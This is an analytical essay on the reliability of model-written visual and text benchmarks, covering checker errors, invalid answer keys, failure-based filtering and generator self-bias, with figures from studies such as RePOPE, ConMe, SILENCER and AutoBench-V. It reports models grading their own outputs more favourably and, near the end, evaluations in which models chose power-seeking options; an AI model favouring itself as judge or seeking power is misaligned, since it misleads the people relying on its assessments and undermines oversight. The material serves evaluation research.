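Let $v$ be the share of invalid questions before a check, and $c$ the share of these whose fault the checker can't see because it makes the same mistake. If the checker catches a share $s$ of the other invalid questions and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the valid ones, the share of invalid questions afterwards is

$$v'=\frac{v\,[1-s(1-c)]}{v\,[1-s(1-c)]+(1-v)(1-f)}.$$

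Take 1,000 questions, 100 of them invalid, and a checker that catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid questions:

| Share of errors in common | Invalid questions removed | Valid questions removed | Invalid share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 | 1.2% |
| Half | 45 | 45 | 6.0% |
| Four fifths | 18 | 45 | 8.8% |

In the last case the check removes more than twice as many valid questions as invalid ones and barely improves the test. Repeating it wouldn't help much. When half of the errors are shared, 55 invalid questions remain after the first check, and a second check of the same kind would remove at most about five of them, along with another 43 or so valid ones.

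A developer can estimate $c$ by collecting questions that people have found to be faulty and counting how many the checker approves. Planted errors are easier to produce, but they can make the checker look much better than it is. The same test would be useful wherever one model both writes and screens questions, as o1 did for MoHoBench, where some of the questions it screened were its own.

### What programs leave unchecked

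A program checks answers against a description of the scene, so it can't detect errors in that description. If the description of the kitchen photograph lists four oranges, the program will confirm "four" whether or not the photograph shows four. PROVE depends on the human caption, MMBench-Live on the tools' reports and Program-Verified Self-Evolution on the small model's data, so each is only as accurate as its source.

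Programs also do little to check whether a question is clear. The question "How much higher is China than the U.S.?", with the answer key 994, passed every check in Program-Verified Self-Evolution. The question doesn't include what is being measured, though the infographic presumably does. When the model had to guess without the image, one of its answers was that China is about 3,000 miles taller.

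It is even harder to verify that a question fits its theme. MMBench-Live filters images for each task and requires its generators to follow the task's definition, but the final check compares only the answers. Its published example for "object localization" asks how many bottles there are, and its example for "celebrity recognition" asks which landmark a picture shows. Both may fit MMBench's definitions, which could be broader than the labels. Comparing answers can't settle this, because an answer can be correct even if the question tests a different ability from the one intended.

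A fixed template can guarantee a simple theme. For example, a template that counts objects always produces a counting question. For fire hazards, a developer could write a template that matches any flammable object touching a hot one. The description would have to record which objects are hot and which can burn. A photograph seldom shows this directly, so a model would have to infer it, and someone would have to check those inferences as well.

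## What invalid questions do to test scores

No method of checking removes every invalid question, so a finished test usually contains some. Let $v$ be the share of invalid items, $a$ a model's accuracy on the valid ones, and $b$ the share of the invalid ones on which it matches the answer key. The model's score is the weighted mean

$$S=(1-v)\,a+v\,b.$$

The developer wants to know $a$ but sees only $S$. The difference, $S-a$, equals $v(b-a)$, so invalid items raise a model's score when $b$ is greater than $a$ and lower it when $b$ is less. If two models match the same share $b$ of the invalid keys, the invalid items shrink the gap between their scores but can't reverse their order.

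### Off-theme questions

Suppose that 15% of the questions in a test of fire hazards really test counting or colours. Model A answers 50% of the on-theme questions and 70% of the off-theme ones correctly. Model B manages 48% and 90%. Their scores are

$$S_A=0.85\times 50+0.15\times 70=53.0,\qquad S_B=0.85\times 48+0.15\times 90=54.3.$$

Model B scores higher overall, although model A is better at spotting fire hazards. With these accuracies, model B overtakes model A once more than 9.1% of the questions are off-theme. Nobody can tell how many real tests exceed that share without separate counts of off-theme questions.

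### Questions about absent things

Suppose that 10% of the items are absent-element questions whose keys treat the missing element as present. One model answers 70% of the valid items correctly and gets no credit for pointing out the false premises of the invalid items, so it scores $0.9\times 70=63.0$. A second model answers only 68% of the valid items correctly, but it answers the invalid items as if the missing elements were present and matches half of their keys, so it scores $0.9\times 68+0.1\times 50=66.2$.

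The more accurate and more honest model scores three points lower. In this example, an invalid share of 3.8% is enough to reverse the ranking. Matching half the keys is the expected result of guessing on yes/no questions. With four options, guessing would match a quarter of them, and the second model would still lead with 63.7.

A similar problem affects POPE, a widely used test that asks "Is there a [object] in the image?" about 500 photographs. Its answer keys come from human-made object labels in the COCO collection. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people label the photographs again. Of the questions with the key "yes", 9.3% named an object that was not there, such as a "motorcycle" that was really a scooter, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" keys were wrong. The questions don't presuppose the object, so a model can answer "no", but if the key is wrongly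 "yes", it loses a point for the correct answer.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong keys, dropped the ambiguous questions and re-ranked 17 models by F1, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. Their accuracy was almost equal on the original keys (89.5% and 89.4%), but on the corrected keys the smaller model scored 91.6% and the larger 94.9%. Dropping the ambiguous questions also contributed to these changes.

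The published counts also give a rough idea of $b$. In the version of POPE that picks absent objects at random, InternVL2.5-26B must have matched between 51 and 75 (36% to 54%) of the roughly 140 wrong "yes" keys, and InternVL2.5-78B between 21 and 33 (15% to 24%). A model could therefore plausibly match half of such keys. In the same version, correcting the keys nearly doubled most models' false "yes" answers, so the wrong keys had left about half of the errors the test was meant to count uncounted.

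### How large a lead is safe

A developer who knows $v$ but not $b$ can still work out which leads are too large to come from invalid items alone. Since $b$ lies between 0% and 100%, the invalid items can shift the difference between two models by at most $100v$ points. This happens when one model matches every invalid key and the other matches none. If 5% of the items are invalid, a lead of more than five points must therefore be partly real, apart from sampling error. If the two models' match rates on the invalid items differ by at most 20 points, a lead of more than one point is enough.

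This helps explain why some clean-ups barely change the order of models. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models before and after filtering their pool of benchmark questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.98. But the models' averages on the filtered questions ranged from 25% to 67%, so most pairs were too far apart for a modest number of bad questions to reverse their order. In addition, most of the removed questions were easy or answerable without the image, rather than defective. A developer comparing two models one point apart can therefore take little reassurance from the correlation.

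### Keeping the questions that models fail

Keeping only the candidates that models get wrong makes a test harder but also raises its share of invalid questions. If models fail a share $h$ of the invalid candidates and a share $k$ of the valid ones, the invalid share among the questions kept is

$$v'=\frac{v\,h}{v\,h+(1-v)\,k}.$$

Suppose that 5% of the candidates are invalid, and that models fail 80% of these but only 20% of the valid ones. If the test keeps only the questions that models fail, its invalid share is $v'=0.04/(0.04+0.19)$, or 17.4%, more than three times the original share. The effect also grows as models improve. If they fail only 5% of the valid candidates, the same rule produces a test in which 46% of the questions are invalid. MoHoBench's rule of keeping questions that models tried to answer carries the same risk.

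Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a picture. People have relabelled all of them twice, and by the more recent relabelling 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among the photographs that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. In terms of the formula, this strictest filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the photographs it kept had one correctly labelled object that no model could name, which is the kind of picture a developer would be looking for.

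The pattern also appears in questions about images. VQA v2 has ten human answers to each question and uses the most common one as the key. Guo called a key disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. Keys were disputed for 19% of questions overall and for 66% of the questions that six vision-language models all failed. A disputed key may still be correct, so this is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result.

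Two other tests built from models' failures did not have this problem. In ImageNet-A, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the pictures that could be decided, about the same share as in ImageNet. In AdVQA, which kept questions that had fooled a model, 10.5% of the answer keys were disputed, a smaller share than in VQA v2. The main reason is probably that people reviewed what the filter kept in both tests. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet photographs without this review, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%.

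A test with many invalid questions can still rank models fairly well. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that a classifier failed at all 324 zoom settings. In the half taken from ImageNet, 32% of the pictures had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet when Guo scored models only against the classes that people had found in the pictures, the top ten models moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose by only one point, because it gained credit for correct answers but lost credit for wrong labels it had matched.

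### ConMe: 20% errors and a stable average

*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of selection to questions written by a model. The test covers compositional reasoning, such as telling which object has which attribute. GPT-4V wrote questions about 919 photographs after receiving four weaker models' descriptions of them. It then received those models' answers and wrote harder questions. *ConMe* kept each two-option question that at least one of the four models answered incorrectly. The finished test has 24,347 questions.

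Huang and colleagues then reviewed questions in random order until they had 1,000 valid ones, and found errors in about 20% of those they read. It is unclear how much the filtering raised this share. Judging by the four models' scores before and after the first round of filtering, that round removed about half of the questions. If the second filter was no stricter, filtering can at most have doubled the invalid share, so at least 10% of GPT-4V's candidate questions were invalid before filtering.

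Huang and colleagues argue that the test's errors hardly matter because they were largely independent of the models' mistakes. The average score of seven models was 65.3% on the whole test and 64.8% on the verified questions. But some models scored higher on the verified questions and others scored lower, which the average doesn't show. The last column shows how often each model matched the key of an invalid question, as estimated from the score formula with $v=0.2$.

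| Model | Whole test | Verified questions | Implied match with invalid keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.1% | 81.8% | 73% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 79.7% | 82.1% | 70% |
| Idefics2 | 70.1% | 72.1% | 62% |
| InstructBLIP Flan-T5 | 58.5% | 59.8% | 53% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 64% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 57.5% | 54.9% | 68% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna | 53.6% | 46.2% | 83% |

The estimates in the last column have a margin of error of roughly ten to twelve points, so most of the differences could be chance. InstructBLIP Vicuna's drop to 46.2% could not be, and a different mix of questions can't explain it either, because the model scored between 52% and 55% on each of the test's three parts. It may have dropped because it was the weakest of the four filtering models. Many valid questions got into the test because it had failed them, while questions with wrong answer keys got in because better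 models disagreed with the keys. With only two options, a model that misreads the picture in a wrongly keyed question picks the keyed answer and is marked correct.

The invalid questions made the models look more alike. The gap between the best and worst scores was 26.5 points on the whole test and 35.9 points on the verified questions. The top two models also changed places, though the differences between their scores are too small to be meaningful.

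Using models to select questions also distorts comparisons between models, even when every question is valid. The four models used to filter questions for ConMe scored 29 to 33 points lower on it than on SugarCrepe, the older test that supplied the photographs. The other three models, including GPT-4V, scored 11 to 15 points lower. Some of the filtering models' extra loss comes from their use as filters.

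### SABRE: reviewing everything the filter keeps

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system for building difficult visual tests. GPT-5.4 writes a specification with a question and answer key, image models draw or edit the picture, and Gemini 3.5 Flash tries to answer. The system discards every candidate that Gemini gets right. Lan and colleagues point out that a wrong answer shows only that a candidate is difficult, not that it is valid, because the error may result from a failed edit, an ambiguous question or a wrong key. People therefore review every remaining candidate and can reject it, rewrite the question or key, or repair part of the picture.

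For one type of test, in which an unexpected object replaces a familiar one, they estimate that about 50 of every 100 candidates pass the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of these as they are, accept 10 after a repair and reject 10, so 20 of the 50, or 40%, are faulty. If Gemini failed every faulty candidate, 20 of the original 100 were faulty and the filter doubled their share from 20% to 40%. If Gemini answered some of them "correctly", more than 20 of the original 100 were faulty. The figures illustrate typical costs and are not a count, but they suggest that ConMe's 20% was not unusual.

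Lan and colleagues put the review at 35 to 70 minutes of human work per 100 candidates, including repairs, plus $17 to $22 for the models. At that rate, there is little excuse for publishing a test of a few hundred items without checking the filter's output.

### Correcting AutoBench-V's scores

AutoBench-V, in which examiner models write questions from picture descriptions, reports scores and human checks for each level of difficulty. The average accuracy of its nine models falls from 59.4% on easy questions to 30.5% on hard ones. The students who checked the questions accepted 95.20% of the easy ones but only 84.55% of the hard ones, so faulty questions could explain some of the drop.

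Solving the score formula for accuracy on the valid items gives

$$a=\frac{S-v\,b}{1-v}.$$

If models never match the key of an invalid item, $b=0$ and the corrected averages are $59.4/0.952=62.4\%$ and $30.5/0.8455=36.1\%$. The gap shrinks to about 26 points. Other values of $b$ change the result:

| Share of invalid keys that models match | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.4% | 30.5% | 28.9 points |
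| 0% | 62.4% | 36.1% | 26.3 points |
| 25% | 61.1% | 31.6% | 29.6 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 27.0% | 32.9 points |

At about 20%, the correction leaves the gap unchanged, and above that the gap grows. The calculation assumes that everything the students rejected was invalid and everything they accepted was valid, that the same rates hold for every theme, and that $b$ is the same for easy and hard items. It is doubtful that everything they accepted was valid, since the students did not judge whether a question fitted its theme. Still, the gap stays large throughout the table, so hard items really were harder for these models. The order of the models at the hard level is much less certain. With 15% of the items invalid, a 13-point difference in $b$ would produce a two-point lead, which is about the spread among the four best models.

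### Scores below chance

A model that guesses among four options should get about 25% right. Bao and colleagues report 135 scores, one for each combination of model, theme and level. Fifteen are below 25%, 13 of them at the hard level. Each score is based on at most 240 pictures, so a guessing model would usually score within about six points of 25%. Seven scores are below 19%, which is too low to be explained by bad luck. Bao and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the test challenges the models and that the text no longer gives the answers away.

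Difficulty alone does not explain scores below 25%. A model that guesses at random among four options because a question is too hard will match the key a quarter of the time, even if the key is wrong. To score lower, it has to favour an option other than the keyed one. That option may be false but tempting, as AutoBench-V's replacement options are meant to be. It may also be the right answer to a question with a wrong key, or a second right answer.

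Invalid items at the published rate can explain only part of these below-chance scores. A model that guessed on every valid hard item and never matched the key on an invalid one would score $0.8455\times 25=21.1\%$. The nine models averaged 20.8% on hard spatial questions, but Llama-3.2-90B-Vision got only 14.6%. Invalid items alone would lower a guessing model's score that far only if 42% of the questions were invalid. Either the spatial questions were invalid far more often than the average hard question, or tempting wrong options caused much of the shortfall.

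SABRE shows that tempting options can push scores below chance even when people have checked the items. One part of the test asks about things the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the right option is always "unknown". Four of six models from 2026 scored below the 25% chance level on this part: Gemini 3.5 Flash (11%), Kimi-k2.6 (17%), GPT-5.4 (23%) and Grok-4.3 (23%). Gemini's low score is partly due to its role as the filter, but the other three had no such role.

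Some of AutoBench-V's published items have doubtful answer keys. One hard item asks where a Siamese cat is in relation to a curtain and a window. The keyed answer is that the cat is behind the curtain and not touching the window, but the description the examiner worked from doesn't mention whether the cat touches the glass. Another option, which places the cat behind the curtain with the window behind both, fits the description equally well. A second item asks which region of China a dragon dance reflects. The description doesn't mention a region, but the keyed answer is the north, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet lost the point for choosing the south.

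The models' individual answers can help separate the two explanations. When most models choose the same option and it isn't the key, a person should look at the item. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* searched for such items in MMStar, a test of 1,500 four-option questions, using answers from three models. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, and it wasn't the key. This agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the audit shuffled the answers between questions. The audit therefore treats the 134 questions as candidates for human review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* likewise uses patterns in models' answers to choose which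 text questions experts should inspect. For AutoBench-V, a reviewer would need to see each picture with all four options and mark every true one, because a tempting false option and a second right answer look the same in the scores.

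## Tests written by models compared with tests written by people

A model-written test of fire hazards may be unfair or incomplete even after reviewers have removed every invalid item. It may be unfair because the questions may be easier for the model that generated them than for other models. It may be incomplete because, for example, a generator that overlooks cables will produce no questions about them, and people who review only the finished questions are unlikely to notice the gap. Comparing the test with one written by people can help reveal both problems.

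### Measuring self-bias

A model's score on its own test is not directly comparable with its score on a human-written one, because one of the tests may be harder. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test. If $A(M,T)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on test $T$, and $M_1,\dots,M_K$ are the reference models, the relative performance of $M$ is

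$$R(M,T)=\frac{A(M,T)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A(M_k,T)}.$$

The self-bias of $M$ is then

$$B(M)=R(M,T_M)-R(M,T_{\text{human}}),$$

where $T_M$ is the test that $M$ wrote and $T_{\text{human}}$ is a human-made test of the same ability. For example, if a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.10. If it scores 50% on the human-made test and the others also average 50%, its relative performance there is 1.00. Its self-bias is 0.10, which is worth six points on its own test.

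Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote text-only tests of mathematics and language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had seen the human-made tests during training. This exposure inflates a model's relative performance on the human-made test, which makes its own self-bias look too small and other models' self-bias look too large. The figures for single models are therefore less reliable than the averages across all seven. The averages are unaffected because the seven models also served as the reference models, so their relative performance on the human-made test must average exactly 1, whichever of them had memorised it. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that the models scored about 10% above the group average on their own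 mathematics tests.

### Where the advantage comes from

To separate the causes, the team changed one part of a test at a time.

| Source of the advantage | How the team isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The model writes the keys for human-made questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of subject | The model's own questions, with new wording and new keys | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
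| Style | The model rewords human-made questions, which keep their keys | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three parts add up to more than the total self-bias in both subjects, so they overlap. Each percentage is one part's share of that sum. OpenAI's o3-mini was used in place of human annotators for the new wording and keys in the second row, so any errors it made affect that estimate.

Wrong answer keys matter most because a generator tends to repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test. In the mathematics tests, o3-mini judged 12.3% of the keys wrong. If a generator matched 70% of its own wrong keys and other models matched 30% of them, the generator would gain $0.123\times 40$, or about five points, on the others without being any better at mathematics.

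A test with only valid items would have no wrong answer keys, so it would lose most of its self-bias. The other two parts of the bias add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these equal 2.7 and 0.8 percentage points. An advantage of 2.7 points could still decide a close comparison, but it is much smaller than the original six.

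### Mixing several generators

The remedy in *SILENCER* has four steps:

1. Each generator lists topics and other features that questions could have, then chooses from the lists of all the generators.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer the question, and its author reconsiders the key after seeing their answers.
4. A program combines the tests. It gives more weight to a generator if its test scores the models much as the combined test does, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

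Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, this reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The results for mathematics, with one of the two ways of writing questions, show how much each stage helped:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
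|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, rewording and reconsidered keys | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With an equal mix of generators as well | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With a weighted mix instead | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing the generators accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely because each model wrote a smaller share of the test. If three generators contribute equally, a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to a third of that, about 0.033. The measured self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

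Wrong keys are the main source of self-bias, but reconsidering the keys on its own reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, probably because most of the wrong keys stayed wrong. By o3-mini's judgment, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one key in nine was still wrong in a test with almost no self-bias. The remedy spreads the undeserved points more evenly among the models, but a developer still has to find the faulty questions.

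Dilution also leaves the generators with a small advantage over models that wrote none of the questions. Another weakness is that the weighting favors tests that agree with one another. Three of the seven generators came from Alibaba's Qwen family or started from a Qwen model. If related models make the same mistakes, their tests will agree and may receive too much weight. An equal mix of unrelated generators avoids this problem and loses little accuracy.

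### When the generator also judges the answers

Some tasks have no single right answer, so a judge has to grade each reply. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied what happens when one model both writes a translation test and grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each language direction. All three then translated the texts, and the model that had written each text graded its translations.

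The team measured bias by comparing the rank a model gives itself with the ranks it gets from the other two:

$$\text{bias}(M)=r(M,M)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{O\neq M} r(M,O),$$

where $r(M,O)$ is the average rank of model $M$ when model $O$ runs the test, and $n$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative bias means that a model favours itself.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each ranked themselves first on average on their own tests of translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own tests, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Only one model can be the best translator, so at least two of the three sets of tests put the wrong model first.

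To measure the effect of writing the test alone, Xu and colleagues had a separate program grade the translations:

| Model | Bias from writing the texts | Bias from writing and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

Grading made the bias larger for all three models, although the effects of writing and grading don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 graded translations of texts that people had written, its bias was −0.44, which is larger than when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations. The formula treats the other two models' rankings as fair, and with only two of them, a shared prejudice could distort the result. Such a prejudice can't fully explain the bias from writing, because the separate program had no connection with any of the three models.

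The bias was strongest in languages that the models write badly. Gemini repeated the same phrases many times in 22.3% of its texts in Aymara and Bemba. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than their rivals did. When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction.

More varied texts also reduced the bias. The team compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. GPT-4.1's bias from writing was −0.296 on the repetitive texts and −0.195 on the varied ones.

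Self-bias matters less when the tested models are much weaker than the generator. All three generators ranked Gemma3-27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third among these models. A developer can therefore trust a strong generator more to compare much weaker models than to compare itself with models of similar strength.

### Self-bias in tests with images

*SILENCER* and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* used only text. For tests that use images, there is good evidence of bias in judging but very little evidence about bias in writing questions.

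In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 vision-language models graded their own and one another's conversations. After the analysis subtracted each judge's general leniency and each model's general quality, every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had the largest bias, at 12.9 points.

An example in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) shows how a model's bias toward its own output can hide a visual mistake. DeepSeek-VL2 described a bow as a blowgun, then scored its own caption 0.940, which was 0.121 above its average. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their averages. A multiple-choice test largely avoids this bias because a program can compare the chosen option with the answer key.

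Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2025) directly checked whether the choice of model that writes the questions biases the results of *ProMQA-Assembly*, a test about videos of people assembling toys. The tested models also receive the instructions and a picture of the parts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote questions with answers. One annotator checked them, and the team kept 20 valid questions from each model. All three models then answered all 60 questions, and the annotator marked the replies.

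| Tested model | GPT-4o's questions | Claude's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% |

Hasegawa and colleagues saw no sign of self-bias. On average, the models scored 37.5% on their own questions and 36.7% on each other's. GPT-4o did best on all three question sets. Gemini's best result was on its own questions, but those were also the easiest set overall.

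With so few questions, the margin of error on this difference is roughly ten points. A self-bias as large as the one in *SILENCER*'s mathematics tests would amount to only about four points at these scores, so the check could easily have missed it. The annotator had also removed invalid questions beforehand, which probably removed most of the wrong answer keys. If wrong keys are the main source of self-bias in image tests too, little of it would have remained to detect.

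AutoBench-V provides only indirect evidence. Bao and colleagues compared the scores of three examiner models on tests written by a single examiner and on tests written by several. The scores differed more from one another on the tests written by several examiners. The team concludes that a single examiner can hide real differences between models. But a wider spread doesn't show which model had an unfair advantage, and it could also come from more varied questions or from chance.

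None of this gives a reliable figure for self-bias in visual tests. Measuring it would take several hundred checked questions from each generator, with every generator answering all of them. Scoring the test again with the unchecked answer keys would show how much of the bias comes from errors.

### Are model-written questions easier?

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage. The instructions for human annotators worked badly as prompts, so the team wrote new prompts and had the model produce eight questions per passage and filter them. One author judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

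The team then kept only valid questions and compared five models on the human-written and generated versions:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

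The CondaQA figures are accuracy in percent. The DROP figures measure the overlap between a model's answer and the key on a scale from 0 to 100.

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o moved from last place to first. A stricter CondaQA score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and three edits of it. By this score, Llama fell from first place (51.2%) to last (36.4%). The percentages are consistent with only 43 or 44 questions in each version of the test, so chance may explain part of these changes.

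The results show little sign of self-bias. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions, but on CondaQA GPT-4o and o3-mini gained much more from them than GPT-4-Turbo did. People supplied the answers to the generated questions, which again removed the wrong answer keys that a generator would probably repeat.

Some of the difference in difficulty probably comes from how the team selected the questions. It kept a generated question only if at least two of three people agreed on the answer, which removed ambiguous ones. DROP's human writers also had to write questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, while GPT-4-Turbo did not. CondaQA had no such rule, though, and its generated version was still easier for most models. Gill and colleagues suspect that breaking the task into small steps made the questions more valid but also simpler.

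Human reviewers would not necessarily notice this, because a simple question can follow guidelines very well. When 16 researchers compared pairs of questions by how well they followed the guidelines, they preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of cases and the human-written one in 32.3%. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 25.0% of cases and the human-written one in 18.8%, and most pairs were ties.

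#### AutoConverter: harder wrong options

*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with images. Its system, AutoConverter, keeps an existing image, question and answer, and has GPT-4o write only the wrong options. GPT-4o uses separate prompts to propose options for different kinds of mistake, such as misreading the image or misunderstanding a concept. It is then prompted to criticise the proposals and pick the three hardest. Finally, it scores from 1 to 5 how likely the question is to have just one right answer. If the score is below 4, it rewrites the options, up to three times.

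On MMMU, the test of university subjects, four models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written options and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Two of the models did better with the new options and two did worse, so the new options were about as hard as the originals. When the team simply asked GPT-4o for wrong options, the average was 46.0%.

That last figure explains much of the apparent conflict with the reading tests. GPT-4o's options were also easier than people's when it was given a simple prompt. AutoConverter closed the gap by aiming for difficulty, producing many candidates and keeping the hardest. Gill and colleagues filtered their questions for validity but not for difficulty.

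GPT-4-Turbo also had to find something worth asking about in a passage and write a question about it, while AutoConverter started with questions that people had written. For the kitchen photograph, a person might notice that the kettle's cable runs out of the frame and ask what a viewer would need to check next. A model could then add three tempting wrong answers, even if it would never have thought to ask about the cable. So models can write hard options for human questions and still write easier questions than people do.

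Making the wrong options harder to rule out can also make some of them correct. Without the step that rewrites doubtful options, the average on MMMU fell to 37.8%, but GPT-4o's score for correctness also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28. Human annotators checked 2,400 questions and found that 95% of those scored 5 were correct, compared with 84% of those scored 4 and 63% of those scored 3. Some of the extra difficulty therefore came from options that were also right. When the team used AutoConverter to build VMCBench, a test of 9,018 questions from 20 existing datasets, people checked the questions that the system had marked as uncertain.

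The team also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write the options, and ranked 18 vision-language models on each set. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.90. The choice of generator therefore made little difference to the overall order, but the correlation does not measure self-bias, because a model could gain a few points on its own options without changing it much. The questions and answers came from the existing datasets, so the generators could not write wrong answer keys.

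### What a generator leaves out

A model that writes test questions may leave out part of a theme because it avoids tasks it can't do. Xu and colleagues compared texts that a model wrote without a translation with texts that it wrote together with one. In Bemba, Gemini's translation error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when it had to supply the translation too, which suggests that it chose texts it could translate. The score fell much less for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89).

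A visual generator that has to supply an answer key may limit its questions in the same way. If it can't tell whether a cable is damaged, it may ask about the kettle instead. Each question would be valid and the generator would do well on the test, but nobody would find out that it can't recognize damaged cables.

Giving the same generator better information can widen a test's coverage. In an early trial for *ProMQA-Assembly*, Hasegawa and colleagues compared prompts with and without detailed labels of each action in the video. With the labels, 25 of 46 questions mentioned detailed steps, compared with only two without them.

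To measure coverage, someone has to decide independently what the test should include. For a test about fire hazards, a fire inspector could list the hazards that matter before seeing any questions, and the developer could then count the questions about each.

#### An early case: tests of behaviour

A set of text-only questions from 2022 shows how much the choice of topics can matter. Perez and colleagues published it with Anthropic to find out whether models express worrying tendencies, such as a desire for power. The set has about 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third, and an early version of Claude wrote most of the rest, with crowd workers checking some of them. The answer key marks the option that would show the tendency, since the questions have no correct answers in the usual sense.

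In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic was enthusiastic about using models to write tests, reporting that they could produce in minutes what took people days or months. It also warned that the questions could contain the model's social biases and invented facts, which might distort the results in ways that are hard to trace.

Later critics found that models answered the two kinds of question very differently. In the 2024 project *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking option in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. A developer could have reached opposite conclusions about whether Haiku tends to seek power, depending on which set of questions they used.

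Neither result is clearly correct. The project found wrong answer keys, missing answer options and irrelevant details in the dataset, and the human-written questions had faults too. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the quality of the model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 on average and the human-written ones 7.2. It may have preferred the style of another model, but the human-written questions were evidently not a flawless standard. Any measure of self-bias that uses a human-made test as its standard has the same weakness.

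The critics then reduced the gap to two or three points by extracting the main topics from the human-written questions and putting them into the prompts for a newer model. The newer model was not enough without these topics, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from differences in what the questions were about. The team left the topics out of its final dataset because the human writers had not covered everything of interest either.
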